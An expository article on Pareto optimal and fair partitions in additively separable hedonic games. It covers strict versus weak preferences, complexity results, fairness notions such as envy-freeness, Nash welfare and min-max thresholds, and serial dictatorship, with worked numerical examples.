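# Pareto Optimal and Fair Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Strict and Weak Preferences

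## The model, Pareto optimality, and what strict and weak preferences mean

An additively separable hedonic game is a mathematical model of how individuals divide into groups. Each player gives every other player a number, positive for someone she wants in her group and negative for someone she would rather avoid, and judges a group by adding up the numbers she gave its other members. A manager who splits twenty employees into project teams using such scores faces a game of this kind. There can be any number of groups of any size, so all twenty employees may end up together, or each may work alone. Economists and computer scientists study which divisions are good and how much computation it takes to find one.

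For decades after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, game theorists studying coalitions mostly took them as given and asked how the members should share what they earned together. In *Hedonic Coalitions*, Greenberg and Dreze (1980) made a player's utility depend on both the goods she consumes and the coalition she belongs to. Later authors made it depend on the coalition alone. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002) defined additively separable games in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, though they were mainly interested in stability, meaning whether anyone would want to leave her coalition for another. The computational study of optimal and fair partitions in these games began in earnest with *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* by Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), and most of the definitions below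 follow theirs.

### The model

Let $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ be the set of players. A coalition is a non-empty subset of $N$. A partition $\pi$ divides $N$ into coalitions so that each player is in exactly one, and $\pi(i)$ is player $i$'s coalition. In a hedonic game, each player ranks all the coalitions that contain her, possibly with ties, and does not care how the other players group themselves. Aziz and Savani (2016), in *Hedonic games*, define the model by this feature. For example, with three players, player 1 is indifferent between the partitions $\{\{1\},\{2,3\}\}$ and $\{\{1\},\{2\},\{3\}\}$ because she is alone in both.

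A full ranking is a great deal to ask for. Each of twenty players belongs to $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ possible coalitions. Additive separability cuts this to nineteen numbers per player. Player $i$ assigns a valuation $v_i(j)$ to each other player $j$, and her utility from a coalition $S$ that contains her is

$$u_i(S) = \sum_{j \in S \setminus \{i\}} v_i(j).$$

Agent $i$ prefers $S$ to $T$ when $u_i(S) > u_i(T)$ and is indifferent when they are equal. Her utility in a partition, $u_i(\pi)$, is her utility from $\pi(i)$. Her utility is 0 if she is alone, because there are no values to add. The game is symmetric if $v_i(j) = v_j(i)$ for every pair, so a single number $v(i,j)$ describes each pair.

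This saving limits the preferences the model can represent. A newcomer adds the same amount to a player's utility whoever else is present, so the model cannot represent someone who enjoys either of two colleagues but cannot stand both at once. In the running example in the chapter by Aziz and Savani, three players all like pairs best, being alone second and the group of three least. Since player 1 prefers $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ to being alone, $v_1(2)$ and $v_1(3)$ must both be positive. Their sum is then positive too, so she would have to prefer the group of three to being alone. But she ranks that group last, so no choice of valuations reproduces her ranking.

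### Pareto optimality and individual rationality

A partition $\pi'$ Pareto dominates a partition $\pi$ if

$$u_i(\pi') \ge u_i(\pi) \text{ for every } i \in N, \quad \text{and} \quad u_j(\pi') > u_j(\pi) \text{ for some } j \in N.$$

A partition is Pareto optimal if no partition dominates it. Bullinger (2020) points out in *Pareto-Optimality in Cardinal Hedonic Games* that Pareto optimality is also a kind of stability, because whenever a player proposes a partition she likes better, another player has a reason to veto it.

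Every game has at least one Pareto optimal partition. Any partition with the largest possible total utility is Pareto optimal, because a partition that dominated it would have a larger total. But Pareto optimality doesn't depend on adding or comparing the utilities of different players. Doubling all of player 1's valuations doesn't change her ranking of coalitions, so the same partitions remain Pareto optimal, although the partition with the largest total may change.

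A partition is individually rational if no player would be better off alone, which in these games means

$$u_i(\pi) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i \in N.$$

Neither property guarantees the other, as a three-player game shows. Let the valuations be symmetric, with $v(1,2) = 3$, $v(1,3) = 3$ and $v(2,3) = -7$. Player 1 likes both other players, who strongly dislike each other. There are five partitions.

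| Partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Pareto optimal? | Individually rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3} | 3 | 3 | 0 | yes | yes |
| {1,3}, {2} | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes | yes |
| {1,2,3} | 6 | −4 | −4 | yes | no |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| {1}, {2,3} | 0 | −7 | −7 | no | no |

The partition into single players is not Pareto optimal, because $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ makes players 1 and 2 better off and leaves player 3's utility unchanged. The partition $\{1\},\{2,3\}$ is not Pareto optimal either, because the partition into single players Pareto dominates it. The partition $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ is Pareto optimal because it is the only one that gives player 2 her highest possible utility, so any change makes her worse off. The same argument applied to player 3 shows that $\{1,3\},\{2\}$ is Pareto optimal.

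The group of three is Pareto optimal even though players 2 and 3 each get $3 - 7 = -4$ and would rather be alone. Player 1 gets 6 there and at most 3 anywhere else, so every alternative makes her worse off. Bullinger notes that a Pareto optimal partition can impose a large loss on one player for a small gain to another. Here, compared with $\{1,2\},\{3\}$, player 1 gains 3, while player 2 loses 7 and player 3 loses 4.

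### Two senses of "strict"

The computational papers call preferences strict when no player values another at exactly zero:

$$v_i(j) \ne 0 \text{ for all } i \ne j.$$

Aziz and colleagues define "strict" this way, as does the companion paper, *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* (2010). That paper also sets $v_i(i) = 0$ by convention, and this zero does not affect whether preferences are strict. Weak preferences allow zeros but do not require them, so strict preferences are a special case. A method that works for all weak preferences therefore works for strict ones too, and a problem that is hard under strict preferences is at least as hard under weak ones.

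Elsewhere in the theory of hedonic games, "strict" means something stronger. *Computing Desirable Outcomes in Coalition Formation* (Bullinger, 2022) defines a preference order in a general hedonic game as strict if it is antisymmetric, meaning that a player is never indifferent between two different coalitions containing her. In an additively separable game, this means that her utilities for the $2^{n-1}$ coalitions containing her are all different.

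The stronger condition implies the weaker one, because if $v_i(j) = 0$, player $i$ gets utility 0 from both $\{i\}$ and $\{i,j\}$ and is indifferent between them. The converse is false. In the three-player game above, no valuation is zero, but player 1 gets 3 from both $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$.

The stronger condition is much harder to satisfy in practice than the weaker one, which only requires that no player value another at zero. Suppose the valuations are whole numbers. A player's $2^{n-1}$ utilities all lie between the sum of her negative valuations and the sum of her positive ones, so they can all be different only if the absolute values of her valuations add up to at least $2^{n-1} - 1$. If players score one another from −10 to 10, a game with seven players already violates the stronger condition, because the absolute values of six scores add up to at most 60 and the condition requires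 at least 63.

It is also all that the main algorithm needs, because it gives each player a unique top coalition in any set of available players. Let $A$ be a set of players that includes $i$, and let

$$T = \{i\} \cup \{j \in A : v_i(j) > 0\}.$$

Compare $T$ with any other coalition $S \subseteq A$ that contains $i$. The difference in her utility is

$$u_i(T) - u_i(S) = \sum_{j \in T \setminus S} v_i(j) \; - \sum_{j \in S \setminus T} v_i(j).$$

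Every term in the first sum is positive by the choice of $T$, and every term in the second is negative because the valuations of players outside $T$ are not positive and, by strictness, not zero. Because $S$ differs from $T$, at least one of the sums has a term, so the difference is greater than zero. She therefore strictly prefers $T$ to every other coalition she could form from $A$. Lower-ranked coalitions may still tie, as player 1's two pairs do, but her top coalition, $\{1,2,3\}$, is unique.

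This is why the two senses are easy to confuse. Aziz and colleagues use both in a single proof. They first say that serial dictatorship, in which players take turns choosing their top coalition, is well defined when preferences over coalitions are strict. They then observe that it is also well defined when no valuation is zero, which is the condition that matters for additively separable games.

A player's top coalition is no longer unique if she values some of the available players at zero. If player $i$ values $k$ of them at zero, she can add any selection of them to $T$ without changing her utility, so she has exactly $2^k$ top coalitions. If $v(2,3)$ is changed from −7 to 0 in the example, player 2 gets 3 from both $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ and is indifferent between them. The other two players prefer $\{1,2,3\}$, which gives utilities of $(6,3,3)$, to $\{1,2\}$ with player 3 left alone,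 which gives $(3,3,0)$.

### How hard a question about partitions can be

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes never exceeds some fixed power of the size of its input, which here is a list of $n(n-1)$ valuations for $n$ players. To check whether a partition is individually rational, one adds up each player's valuations of her partners and looks for a negative total, which takes fewer than $n^2$ additions. Checking whether one partition dominates another is about as quick. Going through all partitions takes far longer, because their number grows much faster than the input. Three players have 5 partitions, ten have 115,975, and twenty have about 52 trillion, although twenty players supply only 380 valuations. A polynomial-time algorithm therefore cannot go through every partition, and Aziz and colleagues gave one that finds a Pareto optimal partition under strict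 preferences without doing so.

Whether some partition gives the players a total utility of at least 100 is a yes-or-no question. Finding such a partition may be laborious, but anyone who has one can prove the answer is yes by presenting it and adding up the utilities. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have short proofs like this that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists. Aziz and colleagues showed that finding a partition with the largest total utility is NP-hard, even when preferences are symmetric and strict. NP-hardness concerns the worst case as games grow, so brute force can still solve a ten-player game. A weakly NP-hard problem may be difficult only when the valuations have many digits,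 whereas a strongly NP-hard one stays difficult even when they are small.

For the question "is this partition Pareto optimal?", it is instead the answer no that has a short proof, namely a partition that dominates the given one. In the example, $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ proves that $\{1\},\{2\},\{3\}$ is not Pareto optimal. A single partition can't prove a yes answer in this way, because yes is a claim about every other partition. Questions whose no answers have short, checkable proofs form the class coNP, and a question is coNP-complete if it belongs to this class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Aziz and colleagues proved that checking Pareto optimality is coNP-complete, again even for symmetric and strict preferences. So under strict preferences, checking whether a partition is Pareto optimal is presumably harder than finding one that is. This is possible because someone looking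 for a Pareto optimal partition can build one whose optimality is easy to prove, while a checker has to deal with whatever partition is given.

The last class, $\Sigma_2^p$, covers questions that combine the two difficulties. One example is whether a game has a partition that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free, meaning that no player would rather take another's place in that player's coalition. In other words, does there exist an envy-free partition $\pi$ such that, for all partitions $\pi'$, $\pi'$ does not dominate $\pi$? Even given the right $\pi$, confirming that it is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, define $\Sigma_2^p$ as the class of questions with this form, one "there exists" followed by one "for all" and then a condition that can be checked in polynomial time. It contains both NP and coNP, and its complete questions are those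 at least as hard as everything else in it. Aziz and colleagues proved that the question about envy-freeness is one of them. If P equalled NP, every question in these classes could be solved in polynomial time, as Arora and Barak show, but few researchers expect that. In practice, integer programming software handles many NP-hard problems of moderate size, but unless NP equals $\Sigma_2^p$, there is no general way to write a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete question as a single integer program of polynomial size.

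## Choosing a fairness condition

Pareto optimality puts no limit on how unevenly a partition treats the players. In the three-player game above, with $v(1,2) = v(1,3) = 3$ and $v(2,3) = -7$, the Pareto optimal partition $\{1,2,3\}$ gives player 1 a utility of 6 and the other two −4 each. Anyone who wants a fair partition has to add a condition, and the same partition often satisfies some of the usual conditions but not others.

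### Envy, and a trap in its definition

Aziz and colleagues call a partition envy-free if "no player has an incentive to replace another player". They don't say whether the two players may belong to the same coalition.

Barrot and Yokoo (2019), in *Stable and Envy-free Partitions in Hedonic Games*, allow envy only between coalitions. In an additively separable game, their definition says that player $i$ envies player $j$ in partition $\pi$ if

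$$\pi(i) \ne \pi(j) \quad \text{and} \quad u_i\big((\pi(j) \setminus \{j\}) \cup \{i\}\big) > u_i(\pi).$$

The left side of the inequality is the utility $i$ would get after taking $j$'s place. A partition is envy-free if no player envies another. The partition with all players in one coalition is envy-free in every game, as Barrot and Yokoo note, because no two players are in different coalitions.

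Nguyen and Rothe (2016), in *Local Fairness in Hedonic Games via Individual Threshold Coalitions*, leave out the requirement of different coalitions. Their condition is

$$u_i(\pi) \ge u_i\big((\pi(j) \setminus \{j\}) \cup \{i\}\big) \text{ for every } i, j \in N.$$

Suppose $i$ and $j$ are both in coalition $S$. Player $i$ is already there, so "replacing" $j$ means removing $j$. This changes $i$'s utility from $u_i(S)$ to $u_i(S) - v_i(j)$, which is an improvement exactly when $v_i(j) < 0$. So besides ruling out envy between coalitions, the condition forbids putting a player together with anyone she values below zero. Every partition that meets it is individually rational, and the coalition of all players meets it only if no valuation is negative.

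Whether the three-player game has a partition that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free depends on the definition of envy-freeness. If players can envy only members of other coalitions, $\{1,2,3\}$ is both. If they can also envy members of their own coalition, $\{1,2,3\}$ is not envy-free, because players 2 and 3 would each go from −4 to 3 if the other left. The other two Pareto optimal partitions, $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ and $\{1,3\},\{2\}$, are not envy-free under either definition, because the player left alone would rather take the place of player 1's partner.

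From here on, envy means envy between coalitions. *An Axiomatic and Computational Analysis of Altruism, Fairness, and Stability* (Kerkmann, 2022) also requires the coalitions to be different. In one of its examples, two players share a coalition but would both rather be alone. That partition is envy-free but not individually rational, whereas under Nguyen and Rothe's formula it would be neither. The between-coalitions definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of envy. An employee who likes eight members of her team and mildly dislikes the ninth has no reason to want the ninth member's place, since it is in the same team. The drawback is that envy-freeness no longer rules out bad coalitions, so individual rationality has to be a separate requirement.

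Some authors also use "envy" to mean that a player would like to join another coalition without anyone leaving it. Nguyen and Rothe point out that the absence of this kind of envy is the same as Nash stability, which means that no player would rather move to another existing coalition or be alone. A partition can fail this condition even when nobody wants to take another player's place. This happens when all three players are alone, because player 1 would gain 3 by joining player 2.

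### Envy that the other members would welcome

When player 3 is alone and envies player 2's place beside player 1, it seems relevant whether player 1 would accept the exchange. Suppose $i$ envies $j$. The envy is weakly justified if no remaining member of $j$'s coalition would object to the replacement, and justified if all of them would prefer it. McKay, Cseh and Manlove (2022), in *Envy-freeness in 3D hedonic games*, write these conditions directly in terms of valuations:

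$$\text{weakly justified: } v_k(i) \ge v_k(j), \qquad \text{justified: } v_k(i) > v_k(j), \qquad \text{for every } k \in \pi(j) \setminus \{j\}.$$

Single valuations are enough because the rest of the coalition stays the same, so its contribution to $k$'s utility cancels out.

Barrot and Yokoo illustrate the difference with a symmetric game in which players 1, 2 and 3 value one another at 2 and form a coalition, while player 4 is alone. Player 4 and each of players 2 and 3 value each other at $x$, while players 1 and 4 value each other at −7. For any positive $x$, player 4 envies player 1, because she would get $2x$ instead of 0 in player 1's place. If $x = 1$, players 2 and 3 would object to the change because they value player 1 more. If $x = 2$, they are indifferent, and the envy is weakly justified. If $x = 3$, they prefer player 4, and the envy is justified.

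A partition is weakly justified envy-free if it contains no weakly justified envy, and justified envy-free if it contains no justified envy. Envy-freeness implies weakly justified envy-freeness, which implies justified envy-freeness. Justified envy-freeness is therefore the weakest of the three conditions under Barrot and Yokoo's definitions, although they introduce it as "a stronger notion of fairness".

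In the partition $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ of the three-player game, player 3's envy of player 2 is weakly justified but not justified, because player 1 assigns the same value, 3, to both players. The game has strict preferences, meaning that no valuation is zero, so strictness in this sense does not make the two conditions equivalent. They are equivalent under a stronger sense of "strict", in which a player is never indifferent between two different coalitions.

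Envy of a player who is alone is always justified, because her coalition has no other members who could object. Any partition in which one player is alone and another has negative utility therefore contains justified envy. In $\{1\},\{2,3\}$, for example, players 2 and 3 both have justified envy of player 1.

The case for justified envy-freeness is that it disregards complaints that the other coalition would reject or does not want to act on. The idea comes from school choice. Barrot and Yokoo report that Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez argued that justified envy in that setting could lead to legal action. Full envy-freeness suits a planner who thinks a player's complaint counts even if her would-be partners don't want her.

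### Measures of welfare

Envy-freeness compares a player's utility only with what she herself would get elsewhere. Welfare measures instead combine the utilities of all players into a verdict on the partition. Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off player,

$$\min_{i \in N} u_i(\pi).$$

In the three-player game, egalitarian welfare is 0 for $\{1,2\},\{3\}$, for $\{1,3\},\{2\}$ and for the partition into single players, −4 for $\{1,2,3\}$ and −7 for $\{1\},\{2,3\}$. The maximum is at least 0 in any game, because leaving every player alone gives each a utility of 0, so a partition that maximises egalitarian welfare is individually rational. Such a partition need not be Pareto optimal. In this game, the partition into single players achieves the maximum of 0, but $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ Pareto dominates it.

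Leximin removes this defect by also comparing the utilities of players other than the worst-off. We sort the utilities in each partition from lowest to highest, and the better partition is the one with the higher utility at the first position where the lists differ. The lists for $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ and for the partition into single players are $(0,3,3)$ and $(0,0,0)$, so the first partition is better because its second entry is higher. A partition is leximin optimal if no other partition is better in this sense. Every leximin optimal partition is Pareto optimal, because a partition that dominated it would have a sorted list at least as high at every position and higher at some, and would therefore be better.

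Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the utilities,

$$\mathcal{NW}(\pi) = \Big(\prod_{i \in N} u_i(\pi)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

*Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Pagano and Schlenga, 2026) defines Nash welfare only for individually rational partitions, because two negative utilities would multiply to a positive number. A variation on one of the paper's examples shows how Nash welfare differs from the other measures. The players are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

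- Player $a$ values $b$ at 4, and $c$ values $d$ at 4.
- In return, $b$ values $a$, and $d$ values $c$, at only $x$, which is between 0 and 1.
- Players $a$ and $c$ value each other at 1, as do $b$ and $d$.
- Players $a$ and $d$ value each other at −10, as do $b$ and $c$.

No individually rational partition puts $a$ with $d$ or $b$ with $c$, which leaves two ways to form two pairs. The partition $\{a,b\},\{c,d\}$ gives utilities of $(4,x,4,x)$, with a total of $8+2x$ and a Nash welfare of $2\sqrt{x}$. The partition $\{a,c\},\{b,d\}$ gives everyone 1, with a total of 4 and a Nash welfare of 1. Pagano and Schlenga set $x = 0$, which gives $\{a,b\},\{c,d\}$ the higher total but a Nash welfare of 0. With $x = 0.5$, its Nash welfare is about 1.41, higher than that of $\{a,c\},\{b,d\}$, but its egalitarian welfare is still lower, at 0.5 against 1. So maximizing Nash welfare can make the worse-off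 players lose some utility if others gain enough, but not if the loss leaves someone with 0.

These measures differ in how much they rely on comparing one player's utility with another's. Suppose that $x = 0.5$ and that $b$ and $d$ multiply all their valuations by 4. Their rankings of coalitions stay the same, but the utilities become $(4,2,4,2)$ for $\{a,b\},\{c,d\}$ and $(1,4,1,4)$ for $\{a,c\},\{b,d\}$, so $\{a,b\},\{c,d\}$ now has the higher egalitarian welfare. Egalitarian welfare and leximin make sense only if a utility of 2 means about the same for everyone, an assumption Aziz and colleagues call debatable. A manager could defend it if all employees used the same carefully explained scoring scale.

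The change of scale doubles the Nash welfare of both partitions, so their order stays the same. Pagano and Schlenga count this as a major advantage, because players can't gain influence by "naming the bigger number", as they can when a planner maximises the total. But Nash welfare depends on more than the players' rankings. If $x$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, every player still ranks all coalitions in the same order, but the Nash welfare of $\{a,b\},\{c,d\}$ drops to about 0.89, below that of the other partition.

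Nash welfare's main weakness is that a single utility of 0 makes the whole product 0. In the three-player game, every individually rational partition leaves someone at 0, so $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ and the partition into single players both have Nash welfare 0. The same happens in any game with a player who dislikes everyone or, under weak preferences, a player who values everyone at zero. Pagano and Schlenga consider it natural to discourage leaving players alone when the aim is to form coalitions, but Nash welfare doesn't help choose a partition when someone has to be alone.

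### Thresholds computed player by player

To check for envy, a player has to examine other coalitions, although in a hedonic game she is assumed to care only about her own. This led Nguyen and Rothe to propose local fairness. Each player has a threshold that depends only on her own valuations, and a partition is fair if every player's utility is at least her threshold. Individual rationality is the simplest case, with a threshold of 0 for everyone.

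They define three higher thresholds. Write $v_i(C)$ for the sum of $i$'s valuations of the members of $C$, and let $\sigma$ range over all partitions of the other players. Then

$$\text{MinMax}_i = \min_{\sigma} \max\Big(0, \max_{C \in \sigma} v_i(C)\Big),$$

$$\text{GC}_i = \max\big(0, v_i(N \setminus \{i\})\big),$$

$$\text{MaxMin}_i = \max_{\sigma} \max\Big(0, \min_{C \in \sigma} v_i(C)\Big).$$

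Nguyen and Rothe motivate the min-max threshold with a player who arrives after the others have formed coalitions and may join any of them or stay alone. The threshold is the utility she can guarantee herself even if the others have grouped themselves in the worst way for her. The grand-coalition threshold, $\text{GC}_i$, is her utility when all players form one coalition, or 0 if that is negative. For the max-min threshold, she divides the other players into coalitions herself but must be prepared to end up in the worst one.

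In additively separable games, the max-min and grand-coalition thresholds are always equal. Player $i$ can put all the others in one coalition, so $\text{MaxMin}_i$ is at least $\text{GC}_i$. If $\text{MaxMin}_i$ were larger, she could divide the others so that every coalition was worth more to her than both 0 and $v_i(N \setminus \{i\})$. But these positive values add up to $v_i(N \setminus \{i\})$, so none of them can exceed it. The min-max threshold is never higher than the grand-coalition threshold, because the others may form a single coalition, and then the most player $i$ can get is $\text{GC}_i$.

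In the three-player game, player 1's min-max threshold is 3, because she gets 6 by joining players 2 and 3 if they are together but only 3 by joining one of them if they are apart. Player 2's threshold is 0, because if players 1 and 3 are together, she gets −4 by joining them and 0 by staying alone. Player 3's threshold is also 0. Only the partitions $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ and $\{1,3\},\{2\}$ meet all three thresholds. No partition meets the grand-coalition thresholds of 6, 0 and 0, because player 1 gets 6 only when the other two each get −4.

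Nguyen and Rothe show that in a symmetric game, any partition with the largest total utility is min-max fair. When a player moves to another coalition, the others' utilities change by the same total amount as hers, so a move that helped her would increase the overall total. No such move exists when the total is already at its maximum. Each player therefore does at least as well as she would by choosing freely among the coalitions the others have formed, and her min-max threshold is no higher than that. A partition with the largest total utility is also Pareto optimal, so every symmetric game has a partition that is both Pareto optimal and min-max fair. However, finding a partition with the largest total utility is NP-hard.

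Without symmetry, a min-max fair partition may not exist, even under strict preferences. Nguyen and Rothe give a game with these valuations:

| | of player 1 | of player 2 | of player 3 | Min-max threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's valuation | – | −10 | 15 | 5 |
| Player 2's valuation | −100 | – | 20 | 0 |
| Player 3's valuation | 10 | 20 | – | 20 |

Player 1 reaches her threshold only in a coalition with player 3, and player 3 reaches hers only in a coalition with player 2. All three would therefore have to be together, which would give player 2 a utility of −80.

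Computing the min-max threshold can be difficult, because the worst grouping for a player may be one that splits the people she likes as evenly as possible. Nguyen and Rothe prove that deciding whether the threshold reaches a given number is coNP-complete. But if a player's valuations add up to 0 or less, her threshold is 0, and if none of them is negative, it is her largest single valuation. The grand-coalition threshold takes one addition per other player to compute, so it is quick to check whether a given partition meets every player's threshold. Deciding whether a game has any such partition, however, is NP-complete. For min-max fairness, the same question is NP-hard and lies in $\Sigma_2^p$.

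Thresholds suit a planner who wants to give each player a guarantee she can check from her own coalition alone. They also don't require comparing valuations across players, since multiplying a player's valuations by a positive number multiplies her threshold by the same number. But min-max fairness can be a weak guarantee. If six players all value one another at 1, each has a threshold of 1, so splitting them into three pairs is min-max fair, although each player would get 5 if all six were together.

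### Why fairness has to be combined with Pareto optimality

Here are the verdicts for the three-player game side by side. Nash welfare is undefined where a partition is not individually rational.

| Partition | Pareto optimal | Envy-free | Weakly justified envy-free | Justified envy-free | Utilities, lowest first | Nash welfare | Min-max fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3} | yes | no | no | yes | 0, 3, 3 | 0 | yes |
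| {1,3}, {2} | yes | no | no | yes | 0, 3, 3 | 0 | yes |
| {1,2,3} | yes | yes | yes | yes | −4, −4, 6 | undefined | no |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | no | yes | yes | yes | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| {1}, {2,3} | no | no | no | no | −7, −7, 0 | undefined | no |

The partition into single players is envy-free and individually rational in every game, because taking the place of someone who is alone just means being alone. A manager could satisfy both conditions without reading the employees' scores by having all twenty work separately. Putting everyone together doesn't require the scores either and is also envy-free, though not always individually rational. In the three-player game, these two partitions are the only envy-free ones.

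One response is to restrict the size of coalitions. McKay and colleagues require groups of exactly three, as in some amateur team chess tournaments, and show that an envy-free partition may then not exist, even if all valuations are symmetric and either 0 or 1. When coalitions can be any size, the natural response is to require Pareto optimality as well, which rules out leaving everyone alone whenever another partition would help someone and harm nobody.

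The effect of also requiring Pareto optimality depends on the fairness condition. If a partition meets everyone's threshold but is not Pareto optimal, we can replace it with a partition that dominates it, and repeat until no partition dominates the current one. This process ends because there are finitely many partitions and the total utility rises each time. Nobody's utility falls, so the final partition still meets every threshold. Any game with a threshold-fair partition therefore has one that is also Pareto optimal. The same argument works for partitions that maximize egalitarian welfare.

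A Pareto improvement can break envy-freeness, because helping one player can give another something to envy. When all three players are alone, nobody envies anyone. Pairing players 1 and 2 helps both of them and leaves player 3's utility at 0, but player 3 now envies player 2. The only partition of this game that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free is $\{1,2,3\}$, which gives players 2 and 3 a utility of −4 each, so no partition is Pareto optimal, envy-free and individually rational. If justified envy-freeness replaces envy-freeness, only $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ and $\{1,3\},\{2\}$ meet all three conditions. These two are also the leximin optimal partitions and the min-max fair partitions. Players 2 and 3 are interchangeable in this game, so no condition that treats players alike can separate the two partitions, and a planner could pick one by tossing a coin.

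## Finding a Pareto optimal partition when no valuation is zero

Aziz and colleagues proved that, under strict preferences, a procedure called serial dictatorship finds a Pareto optimal partition in polynomial time. Players take turns as dictator, and the dictator forms a coalition with all the remaining players she values above zero. The players she picks have no say, which keeps the procedure fast and its proof short but can be very bad for them.

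### The procedure

1. Let $A$ be the set of available players. At the start, $A = N$.
2. Pick any player $d$ in $A$ as dictator.
3. Form the coalition $C = \{d\} \cup \{j \in A : v_d(j) > 0\}$.
4. Add $C$ to the partition and remove its members from $A$.
5. If anyone is still available, go back to step 2.

Each round removes at least the dictator, so there are at most $n$ rounds. A player whom a dictator picks never becomes a dictator. A dictator who likes none of the available players ends up alone.

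In the three-player game above, with $v(1,2) = v(1,3) = 3$ and $v(2,3) = -7$, player 1 likes both other players. If she goes first, she takes both, and the result is $\{1,2,3\}$. If player 2 goes first, she takes player 1 and leaves player 3 alone, which gives $\{1,2\},\{3\}$. If player 3 goes first, the result is $\{1,3\},\{2\}$. These are the game's three Pareto optimal partitions. Only $\{1,2,3\}$ is not individually rational, because players 2 and 3 get −4 each.

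### Why the result is Pareto optimal

Suppose the dictators are $d_1, \dots, d_k$, in that order, and they form the coalitions $C_1, \dots, C_k$ of the partition $\pi$. Let $\pi'$ be any partition in which nobody is worse off than in $\pi$. The proof shows that $\pi' = \pi$.

When no valuation is zero, a player has exactly one top coalition in any set of available players. The first dictator's is $C_1$. Since $\pi'$ doesn't make her worse off, it must also contain $C_1$. The remaining players therefore form their coalitions in $\pi'$ among themselves. The second dictator's top coalition among these players is $C_2$, so $\pi'$ must contain $C_2$ as well.

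The same step works for every later dictator. If $\pi'$ contains $C_1, \dots, C_{t-1}$, then $d_t$'s coalition in $\pi'$ is a subset of

$$A_t = N \setminus (C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_{t-1}),$$

and therefore

$$u_{d_t}(\pi') \le u_{d_t}(C_t), \quad \text{with equality only if } \pi'(d_t) = C_t.$$

So $\pi'$ contains $C_t$ too. After $k$ steps, $\pi'$ contains every coalition of $\pi$, so $\pi' = \pi$. No partition dominates $\pi$, because a dominating partition would make nobody worse off and would differ from $\pi$.

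The proof also identifies who would object to a change. In any other partition, the earliest dictator whose coalition has changed is worse off.

The argument fails if a dictator has several top coalitions, as player 2 does when $v(2,3)$ is 0 instead of −7. If she goes first, the procedure as written produces $\{1,2\},\{3\}$, which $\{1,2,3\}$ dominates.

### Running time

On her turn, a dictator checks whether her valuation of each other available player is above zero. She then leaves $A$, so no later dictator checks the same pair again. The number of checks is therefore at most

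$$(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

which is half the number of valuations in the input. For twenty employees, this is at most 190 checks. It takes all 190 if every dictator ends up alone, but only 19 if the first dictator likes everyone.

The procedure is this fast because a dictator's top coalition among the available players is her original top coalition with the unavailable players crossed out. Bullinger notes that this fails in fractional hedonic games, where a player's utility is the sum of her valuations divided by the size of the coalition. Suppose a player values one person at 10 and another at 1. With only the first person she gets $10/2 = 5$, and adding the second lowers this to $11/3 \approx 3.7$, so she leaves the second out. But if the first person is unavailable, she would rather be with the second than alone, so her top coalition now includes someone who was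 not in her original one.

Serial dictatorship uses only the signs of the dictators' valuations, not their magnitudes or the valuations of the players whom the dictators pick. The partition it finds is Pareto optimal however much those players dislike it.

### A game where every order does harm

Consider a symmetric game with four players and these valuations:

$$v(1,2) = v(3,4) = 2, \qquad v(2,3) = v(1,4) = 1, \qquad v(1,3) = v(2,4) = -10.$$

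Each player values one other player at 2 and another at 1, and strongly dislikes the third. If player 1 goes first, she takes players 2 and 4, who value each other at −10. Player 1 gets $2 + 1 = 3$, player 2 gets $2 - 10 = -8$, player 4 gets $1 - 10 = -9$, and player 3 is alone with 0. The result is similarly bad if any other player goes first.

| First dictator | Partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
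|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | {1,2,4}, {3} | 3 | −8 | 0 | −9 |
| Player 2 | {1,2,3}, {4} | −8 | 3 | −9 | 0 |
| Player 3 | {2,3,4}, {1} | 0 | −9 | 3 | −8 |
| Player 4 | {1,3,4}, {2} | −9 | 0 | −8 | 3 |

The first dictator always leaves just one player behind, so the rest of the order makes no difference. Each of the 24 orders leads to one of these four partitions, all of which have a total utility of −14.

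The partition $\{1,2\},\{3,4\}$ gives every player 2, for a total of 8. It is individually rational and envy-free. Player 1 would get 1 in player 3's place, beside player 4, and −10 in player 4's place, beside player 3. Each of the other players would also get 1 or −10 in the other pair, depending on whose place they took.

A player can get more than 2 only by being with both players she likes and without the one she dislikes, which gives her 3. But the two players she likes always value each other at −10, so they would get −8 and −9. Nobody can gain unless two others lose, so $\{1,2\},\{3,4\}$ is Pareto optimal.

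Yet no order of dictators finds this partition. In general, some order finds a partition if and only if we can empty the partition by repeatedly removing a coalition that is the top coalition of one of its members among the remaining players. Here we cannot remove even a first coalition, because each player's top coalition has three members.

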